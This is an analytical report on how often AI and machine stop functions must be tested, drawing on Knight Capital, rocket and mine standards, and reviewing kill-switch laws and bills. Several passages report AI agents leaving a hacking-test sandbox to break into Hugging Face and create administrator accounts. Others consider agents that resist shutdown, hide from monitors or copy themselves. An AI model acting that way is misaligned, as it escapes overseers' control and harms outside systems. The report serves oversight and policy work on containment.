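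Contract terms cover some of what inspection can't. A buyer can require the seller to list every remote function, give notice before using one, keep supplying parts and updates for a fixed period, allow an outside inspection, and pay compensation if it breaks the contract. But a contract can't prevent a shutdown, and the seller's government may overrule it, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed. Compensation would also arrive too late to help an army at war or a hospital with patients in surgery. Such buyers need spare parts on hand and a second supplier they have already tried, both of which are useful whether or not the product has a hidden switch.

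## How often must a stop function be tested before it can be relied on?

How often a stop function should be tested depends on how often it fails unnoticed and how sure people need to be that it will work. A yearly test may be enough for a simple switch but nearly useless for software that changes every month. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no interval, and AI companies have published almost nothing about their drills. Engineers in other industries have dealt with this problem for longer, and some of their methods also apply to AI and robotic systems.

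### Faults that stay hidden

A stop function may sit unused for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for much longer than a fault in a car's brakes, which drivers use on every journey. If a wire corrodes or a password expires, the rest of the system keeps working normally, and people discover the fault only when they need the stop. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses the term "significant latent failure" in its rule-making for this kind of hidden fault. The usual remedy is a proof test, in which staff trigger the stop function on purpose to check that it works.

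Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a fault of this kind in its software for seven years. Its automatic order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old router feature, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, which disabled Power Peg's stop, and did not retest the old code. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

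In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and the setting still switched it on in the eighth server's old code. When the market opened on 1 August, that server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and eventually lost over $460 million.

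Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. While the router kept trading, staff looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

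A retest in 2005 could have exposed the disabled counter, but no test would have revealed the missing halt procedure, because a proof test checks only a stop that exists. Knight had reviewed its controls the year before the accident. According to the SEC, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Test planners therefore have to begin with the ways the system could go wrong and check that some stop covers each of them.

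### Choosing the interval

Engineers can estimate how much protection a given interval buys. Suppose that dangerous faults which nobody would otherwise notice arise at a constant rate, and that staff test the stop function at regular intervals and immediately repair whatever they find. A fault is about equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it lies undiscovered for half the interval. This gives a simple approximation:

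average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of undetected dangerous faults × test interval ÷ 2

"On demand" means when somebody needs the stop. A switch might develop one such fault per million hours, or roughly one in 114 years of continuous service. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand is 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000 ÷ 2, or about 0.44%. Testing every ten years raises this to about 4.4%. The approximation slightly overstates the risk at long intervals, and the exact figure for ten years is closer to 4.3%.

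Even these small percentages matter for a fleet. If a company ordered its 1,000 delivery robots to stop at a random moment, it could expect about 4 to keep moving if it tested them every year and about 44 if it tested them every ten years. This calculation assumes that each robot develops faults independently. A mistake in their shared software could leave the whole fleet moving.

The approximation also assumes that the test reveals every fault. Suppose that a yearly test reveals only nine in ten, perhaps because it confirms that the stop command arrived but not that the brakes held. The faults it misses build up until somebody replaces the equipment. Over a ten-year life, the average probability of failure rises from 0.44% to about 0.83%. A more thorough yearly test would lower that probability more than running the incomplete test twice as often.

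The weakest part of the calculation is usually the fault rate. Makers of valves and relays can estimate it from years of field records. Nobody has a comparable record for the software that halts AI agents, so any rate for it is largely a guess. Software also doesn't wear out at a steady pace. A change in 2005 disabled Knight's counter. A yearly test that included Power Peg would have found the fault within twelve months, while a test after every change would have found it immediately. Testing software after each change therefore matters more than testing it on a schedule, although regular tests are still useful for catching changes that nobody recorded, such as an expired key.

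Testing has its own risks, which limit how often it is practical. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. A good procedure for testing a stop function also needs a check that staff have returned the system to normal.

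### How many successes count as evidence

The interval calculation starts from a known fault rate. An outsider who doesn't know the rate, or doesn't trust the operator's estimate, can ask how many times in a row the stop has worked. If a stop function fails in one attempt out of ten, the chance that it works 29 times in a row is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Twenty-nine successes in a row are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table.

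| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed in a row | Tests needed if the plan allows one failure | Time for the unbroken run at one test a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | About 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 57 years |

As a rule of thumb, the number of consecutive successful tests needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is three divided by that rate. A single successful drill is very weak evidence because it rules out only failure rates above 95%. Five yearly drills without a failure still cannot rule out a failure rate of 45%. A statement that the stop was tested and worked adds little on its own, though an operator may have other good reasons to trust the stop, such as a simple design that engineers understand well.

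The table depends on three assumptions that operators can easily break. The trials must be independent, so that one success does not make the next more likely for reasons that would be absent in an emergency. A developer who halted the same agent 3,000 times in an afternoon, on the same task and server, would mostly learn about that one situation. The trials must also resemble real emergencies. If staff always run them on a quiet weekday morning with the best engineer on duty, the results are a poor guide to how well the stop function would work on a Sunday night. Finally, the system must stay the same throughout, because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate.

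A new model version weakens that last assumption, and how much depends on where the stop acts. Suppose a developer has halted a model 299 times without a failure and then replaces it with a more capable one. If the stop works by refusing users' requests before they reach any model, the old record remains good evidence, because the new model does not change that software. The record is weaker evidence if the stop has to halt agents already at work, because a new version may start more programs or leave keys in places where the old one did not. For example, tests on a model that never created accounts would have been little evidence that a stop could remove the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July 2026.

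For stops that depend on the agents' behaviour, a cautious developer would restart the count of tests with each new version. With a new version every two months and one test a week, the developer would complete about nine tests per version, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly 28%. The developer would instead need to run hundreds of automated trials before each release, with different tasks and servers and with agents that try to avoid the stop. Even those trials would show only how the stop performs against the kinds of evasion the testers thought of. A stop doesn't fail at a constant rate against an agent that looks for weak points, and one successful method of evasion could work every time.

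The developer could divide the stop into detecting the problem, deciding to act, sending the command, halting the work and reaching a safe state, and then retest only the parts that the new version affects. Earlier drills of the staff's ability to answer an alarm at night would still count, because that ability has little to do with the model. The developer also needs to rehearse the whole stop from time to time, because faults often lie in the connections between the parts.

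### Robots, where a full test takes seconds

Industries that already test stop functions differ mainly in how hard it is to run a realistic test. On a factory robot it is easy, because someone only has to press the emergency stop, watch the arm halt and try the reset.

The tester should check different things for each stop category. In category 0, where the power goes off at once, the tester should measure how far the arm travels before it stops. Worn brakes may still stop the arm, but too late for somebody standing nearby. In category 1, the tester should check that the power goes off only after the arm has come to rest. In category 2, where the power stays on, the tester should check that the control system reacts if the arm starts to drift.

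The required test interval depends on the risk. When a machine cannot detect faults in a two-channel system by itself, ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, calls for a manual test at least once a month in the most demanding class and at least once a year in the class below. A factory can easily test its emergency stops more often than that. A daily test that found every fault would cut the average probability of failure in the earlier example from 0.44% to about 0.001%. It would also produce 299 successes in less than a year, and the machine may not change at all in that time. Few AI systems are as easy to test this often, and few stay unchanged for so long.

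### Trading systems, where the test must stay off the live market

Because a trading firm can't withdraw all its orders every day to test its kill switch, the European Union's rules for automated trading combine a yearly review with tests on separate systems. *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which it is connected. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, allows the firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than one physical button, so long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders.

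*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires each firm to assess and validate its trading systems every year. The firm's risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. Each year's assessment includes a stress test of the firm's systems and controls, including the kill function. The firm runs them at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, without affecting its live trading systems.

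Testing under load is a sensible requirement, because people are most likely to need the kill switch when trading is frantic and computers are slow to respond. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool fell behind on the morning of its accident and produced inaccurate reports. But the regulation requires no particular success rate or number of trials. If each annual validation included only one trial of the kill function, it would take 29 years to rule out a 10% failure rate. A test on a separate system can also miss a fault like Knight's, where one live server differed from the others.

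The kill function only cancels unexecuted orders. It does not undo completed trades, and a faulty program may keep sending new orders. Knight's router completed 4 million trades in 45 minutes, so Knight needed above all to disconnect it from the market. A firm that tests only whether it can cancel waiting orders might pass and still suffer the same loss.

The regulation also requires a review before any material change to live trading systems. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) goes further. It says firms must test after each material change and suggests they consider retesting when they alter the kill switch's logic, replace an outside supplier or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. AI developers adjust their models in small steps like these, so a rule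 that required tests only for major releases would miss the accumulated effect.

ESMA also expects firms to test the automatic limits that block faulty orders whenever an event suggests that the limits may not be working, and to record how often the limits block an order. These records are useful because each real use adds to the test record without a separate test. Developers of AI agents could similarly record every halt, including routine ones, and how long it took. They currently have little legal incentive to do so, since only seven of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping.

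### Rockets, where a full test destroys the vehicle

A rocket that leaves its planned path may have to be destroyed before it reaches people. Many rockets carry explosives that a safety officer or an onboard computer can set off to break open the fuel tanks. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis showing that such a system had a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving that by direct trials would take about 3,000 successful destructions in a row, so the rule allowed a statistical model instead. The model had to account for every component's reliability and the effects of storage, transport and handling. Engineers can test components such as detonators and radio receivers in large numbers and combine the results.

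The newer American launch rules require a "highly reliable" flight safety system where a failure could do the most harm, but accept a "reduced reliability" system where a foreseeable failure would cause an expected 0.001 to 0.01 casualties (Federal Register, 2025). AI regulators could likewise demand more evidence that a stop function works for a hospital's system than for a shopping assistant.

Starship's first full test flight exposed a weakness in judging a system by its components. SpaceX launched the rocket from Texas on 20 April 2023. It went off course, and its automatic safety system issued a destruct command. The rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to the aviation regulator that licensed the flight (FAA, 2023). The space journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan reported that the delay lasted about 40 seconds, while the rocket tumbled in one piece. SpaceX said that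 all the detonators had fired as expected. Elon Musk, who runs the company, thought the thickening atmosphere had probably helped to tear the rocket apart, and said the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord.

By that account, the computer detected the danger, the command arrived and the charges exploded, but the explosion was too weak to rupture the tanks promptly. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the detonators fired. The safe state was a rocket in pieces that could no longer fly towards a town, and only a test or a sound calculation of that outcome could have revealed the problem. SpaceX had also automated the decision to destroy the rocket. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that an automatic system takes milliseconds, while a human operator typically takes three to five seconds. Automation therefore saved only a few seconds, and the delay after the command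 was 40 seconds.

Debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and the destruction itself hurt nobody, but the same delay soon after lift-off could have been disastrous. The accident report listed 63 corrective actions for the launch pad, the rocket and the safety system, including more analysis and testing of the safety system and tighter control of design changes. The FAA required SpaceX to show that it had carried them out before flying again. Developers of AI systems rarely face such a condition. For example, OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart its hacking tests on 7 July 2026.

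Rocket operators also have to worry about unnecessary stops. In 2017 a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it, and the company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment. For a system like this, a test record that counts only failures to stop would be misleading. Making a stop more sensitive can reduce missed emergencies, but if it interrupts too much harmless work, staff may ignore it or switch it off.

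### Mines, where the standard is a number

The convention under which states are debating autonomous weapons already contains a numerical standard for weapons that disable themselves. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) applies it to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or similar means, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. As a back-up, each mine must also deactivate itself, for example when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

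Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the 30-day limit. Up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days, and no more than 10 may still function after 120. The back-up must therefore disable at least 990 of the 1,000, or 99%. If the self-destruct mechanism left only 100 mines, a back-up that disabled 90 of them would be enough. Because the treaty sets a limit on the combined result, designers can choose how much to rely on each mechanism. Some danger is still allowed under the treaty, since all 1,000 mines could remain live for part of the three months between the two deadlines.

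The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Its limits are much more precise than anything states have agreed for autonomous weapons, but they cover design and construction. The technical annex does not specify how many mines a state must test or how confident it must be in the result. States report yearly and may describe the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, but no inspector repeats the tests.

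To demonstrate the final limit by trials alone, a state would have to leave about 3,000 mines for 120 days and find every one inert. Testing the two mechanisms separately would take far fewer trials. Twenty-nine self-destruct trials with no failures would rule out a failure rate of 10% or more, and 299 trials of the back-up with no failures, in mines with self-destruction disabled, would rule out a rate of 1% or more. If the mechanisms fail independently, those 328 trials support a combined failure rate below 0.1%, though with about 90% confidence instead of 95%.

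Everything then depends on whether the mechanisms fail independently. A shared battery can make a mine safer, because a dead battery that stops the self-destruct timer may well leave the mine inert too. In a computer system, a shared component is more likely to do harm. A developer might plan to revoke an agent's credentials and, if that fails, shut down its servers. If one administrator account controls both steps, an agent that takes over the account can block both, and hundreds of separate tests of each step would not reveal this weakness. The developer would have to give the second stop its own account and connection, then test whether it still works after an intruder has taken full control of the first stop.

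## Which laws require a kill switch, and do they require tests or disclosure?

Few AI laws require a stop function, and no enacted rule on stopping sets a schedule for testing one. When a law requires a company to report a failure, the report usually goes to a government office, not the public. Politicians in Washington and California have proposed stronger rules, but by late November 2026 neither Congress nor California had enacted a power to order a running AI system to stop.

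### Seven instruments out of forty

Seven of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed have binding requirements on stopping. Only three of the seven cover stopping a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and the older of two South Korean framework acts.

Perez counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required the system to be capable of halting. He also counted orders to end a breach of the law if the operator might have to switch the system off to comply. He excluded measures against a single user, such as blocking an account, because the system keeps running for everyone else. He also excluded laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as the rule in Texas's transport code that officials must suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that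 is unsafe to operate. The EU's kill-function rule for trading firms would presumably be excluded for the same reason. The total therefore understates how strictly some robots and automated systems are regulated.

The total also depends on how the instruments are grouped. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Another twelve are international texts, standards and company frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. If the chatbot laws are counted as one entry and the other twelve are excluded, seven of the remaining sixteen entries contain a stop requirement.

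On the other hand, Perez was generous about what qualified. California's AI Transparency Act is among the seven because it requires providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running wherever else the provider has licensed it. The total includes no laws from Britain, Canada, Australia or India, which had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

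The table sets out the main laws and two American proposals.

| | Duty to have a stop function | Authority to order a stop | Duty to test it | What must be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | National authorities and the European Commission, through withdrawal or recall | None in the stop provisions | Oversight measures, in the instructions to the customer |
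| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | No; a minister may recommend one | The head of any central agency | None in the stop provisions | Any minimum measures the minister sets |
| Korea, AI Framework Act | Not expressly | The science minister, after finding a violation | None in the stop provisions | Nothing about stopping |
| Vietnam, AI law | Implied by a duty to suspend or recall | The competent state agency | None, but the agency may require a reassessment | Nothing; incidents go to the authority |
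| China, 2026 rules on human-like services | Implied by a duty to limit or stop the service | Regulators | None in the stop provisions | Notice to users before a service ends |
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody | No | A safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Nobody | No | A similar framework |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Yes | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No schedule; an audit after each order | Voluntary standards, from the government |
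| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes | State officials | Yes, by independent bodies | More incident reports, to the state |

### Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit kill switch requirement. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must build it so that a human overseer can halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The overseer works for the customer, which the Act calls the deployer. Perez points out that no public authority may use the button or order anyone to press it.

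Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. However, the provider writes the instructions and the deployer usually can't inspect the model, so the deployer may have little basis for that judgement. Other customers can also keep using the system after one deployer suspends its use.

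Many of these systems run on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the developer of such a model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez classes this as a power over the market, not over a running system. The difference is small for customers of a hosted model, because a developer that withdraws the model must refuse their requests, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But withdrawal from the market need not stop agents that the developer runs internally, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

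The Act can also place the duty to stop a system on a company that is unable to stop it. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system legally becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The firm that trained the model may still run it, but owes the new provider only cooperation and technical access, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system complies with the Act. The Act sets the order in which the parties must inform one another of a danger, but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

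South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an "emergency shutdown" power since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that the company is unable to carry out. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister, after an investigation, order an operator to end a violation. It also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that the method was still unsettled when the legislature created the power.

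Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any country he examined. Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. A state agency can also order a suspension or recall when necessary. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can act before any incident if it finds a risk of serious harm.

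China's 2026 rules on AI services that imitate a person took effect in July. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can suspend the service, or order it stopped if the provider refuses to correct a fault. The provider must also plan for a secure shutdown and warn users before the service ends. Perez describes the Chinese rules as instruments of information control that do not deal with how to interrupt a model. The duty to keep records is still useful because investigators will need them after a stop. No other enacted instrument in the survey includes this duty.

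### What American law requires now

Neither California's SB 53 (2025) nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a kill switch or lets an official order a stop. Both require large developers to report certain dangerous incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that SB 53 also requires developers to publish frameworks on how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, and it calls New York's law similar.

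SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting. CalMatters describes it as covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The law defines a catastrophe by outcomes such as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Perez quotes a further category in both states' laws, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its agents' break-in met neither the injury threshold nor this one.

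According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports or companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public can therefore read a developer's plan but not its incident reports. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority within 24 hours, but neither state's law specifies what that authority must do next or gives it power to intervene.

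Federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The section setting up the scheme states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommends internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not mention stopping AI systems. An auditor could choose to examine a company's stop function, but the accord does not recommend this or publication of the results. In October, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for companies, which include checking that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

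### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

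The bill Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company offers such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release a very capable model and stay outside the law until it had completed a calendar year with sales that large. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards.

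A covered company would have to keep all four capabilities the bill distinguishes, from stopping inference to shutting the system down. The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow a system or disable one of its abilities, but would not have to adopt it.

The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

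The Secretary could issue an emergency order requiring the company to take proportionate action, but only after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could come long before anyone is hurt, for example if a model hides its actions from a monitor, but the Secretary could not act on a forecast of danger alone. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

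The department would then have to verify the stop through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other forensic review. This is a strength of the bill, since a company's own assurance would not be enough. But the bill requires no other check on the stop function, and this one comes only after the function has been needed in an emergency. The bill also sets no acceptable failure rate, though the department might add regular tests when it writes the detailed rules.

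The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the law, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty equals about 15 days' revenue for a company at the $500 million annual threshold. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in that much in under four hours, so the largest developers could afford to delay complying.

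The bill also forgives a minor violation or technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would help a company that tests its stop function, finds a fault and repairs it. But the 30 days begin only on discovery, so a company that never tests might never face the deadline, an advantage that a duty to test would remove.

Any nonpublic information a company submitted would be exempt from the federal freedom-of-information law and from state, local and tribal equivalents. The exemption would cover less sensitive facts, such as the number of trials and failures, as well as passwords. Apart from its rules, the department would have to publish only a set of voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due within 180 days. Congress would receive a report after each order.

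### The exclusion for structured testing

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the government's improvised use of export law against Anthropic's models, and claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both. The bill's text fits Anthropic's case better than the break-in, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face.

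Broadband Breakfast therefore doubts that the bill would have covered the break-in. It also reads the bill as applying only to systems offered to third parties, and one of the models in the test was unreleased. This second doubt is weaker, because the bill applies its sales test to the company and defines the technology by the cost of its computing power. An unreleased model might therefore count if its developer already sells another one.

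OpenAI would have had a good defence, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" and the agents were still trying to score well on the test when they attacked. A prosecutor could still argue that the agents were no longer being tested once they left their sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment.

Some exclusion is sensible because researchers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and concealment to study those behaviors. If each success triggered a federal report and a possible shutdown order, companies might run fewer of these tests. A better rule would exclude conduct inside the test environment but cover anything a system does to computers outside it. Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents were being tested.

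Even with that change, a report might have come too late. If the 15 days had started with the security alert on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If they had started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company publicly disclosed the attack. Fifteen days is long enough to prepare a careful account, but an early warning would need a separate, much shorter limit.

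### California's proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to have a kill switch, state in advance the conditions for a shutdown, and undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He mainly objected that it targeted large models regardless of the risk each one posed, according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. SB 53 followed a year later as a compromise based on transparency.

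The break-ins of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he signed an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law but placed no duty on AI companies. The recommendations were to cover how to require a kill switch, place outside evaluators in AI companies, have independent bodies verify the companies' safety frameworks, and extend incident reports to losses of control such as the recent hackings. CalMatters notes that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

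The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes state standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The federal bill would require the ability to shut a model down, but not a demonstration of it.

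Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, reports that under the proposal independent technical bodies would periodically test the stop procedures to check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would plan shutdowns with the cloud providers that host their models, and the plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and cutting off users. The newspaper also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

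Periodic testing is the most important difference from the federal bill, but these accounts don't give the interval or the number of trials. One test a year would provide far too little evidence that the stop is reliable.

The quality of the tests will also depend on who chooses the testers. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they keep getting work. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and recommends that it license them and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. He has ordered agencies to speed up both.

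According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, California officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. The federal bill has no such rule on when an order ends, so a company could spend weeks negotiating the return of a model after the emergency is over.

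The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Either limit would be more useful than the current 15 days if agents had not yet been contained.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. A lawsuit may lead to compensation or stricter conduct, but it is too slow to halt an attack.

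Congress could still override whatever California passes. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. As introduced, it would bar states from adding obligations in those areas. Trahan's office published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but no revised bill had followed a week later.

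The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared on the same day. It includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Lieu will join the House leadership. A federal stop power therefore has better prospects in 2027 than in 2026, but its form is undecided.

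### Who should hold the switch?

Under most rules, the company decides whether a danger is serious enough to justify a stop. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement: Korea's test of imminent harm, and Vietnam's power over systems that predate its law. A developer knows its model best, but it also loses money and time by stopping. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue after the June alert, and no outside official knew enough to overrule them.

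Both the federal bill and California's proposal would let the government order a shutdown and leave the company to carry it out. This is reasonable because officials are unlikely to know which servers and credentials matter, but it works less well when several firms control parts of one system. According to Perez, neither the federal bill nor any law now in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Perez would require whoever controls each of these to keep a way of stopping it.

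Cooperation alone may not be enough. For example, after the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left if it had tried.

Critics worry that a government would misuse a power to stop AI systems. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have been dangerously unclear about who triggers a stop, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The federal bill's definition of lost control supports the worry about misuse. Taken literally, it covers any system that pursues an unintended goal, even a harmless one. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic in 2026, could find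 such an incident if it looked for one.

Lieu says the government should have "clear authority and process", and the bill limits the Secretary through proportionality, consultation, a report to Congress and court review. That is better than how the government handled its June order against Anthropic's models, which it never published or gave a legal basis for, according to Perez. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. The bill would come closer to that standard if it defined lost control more narrowly and gave each order an expiry date.

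A kill switch might also attract attackers, who could use it to shut down a competitor or an enemy's services. Perez notes that each additional person who can order a stop is another person to impersonate. The federal bill reduces this danger by not creating a central switch. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers. An attacker who broke into the department could send a forged order, but the company could check it before acting.

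Attackers could still target the developer's own controls, but a company that hosts a model can already cut off its users. The law would add little risk there if the company authenticated each command and kept the stop function out of the model's reach. Chips that run only while an authority keeps renewing their permission would be much riskier, because an ordinary fault or an attacker who blocked the renewals could stop all of them.

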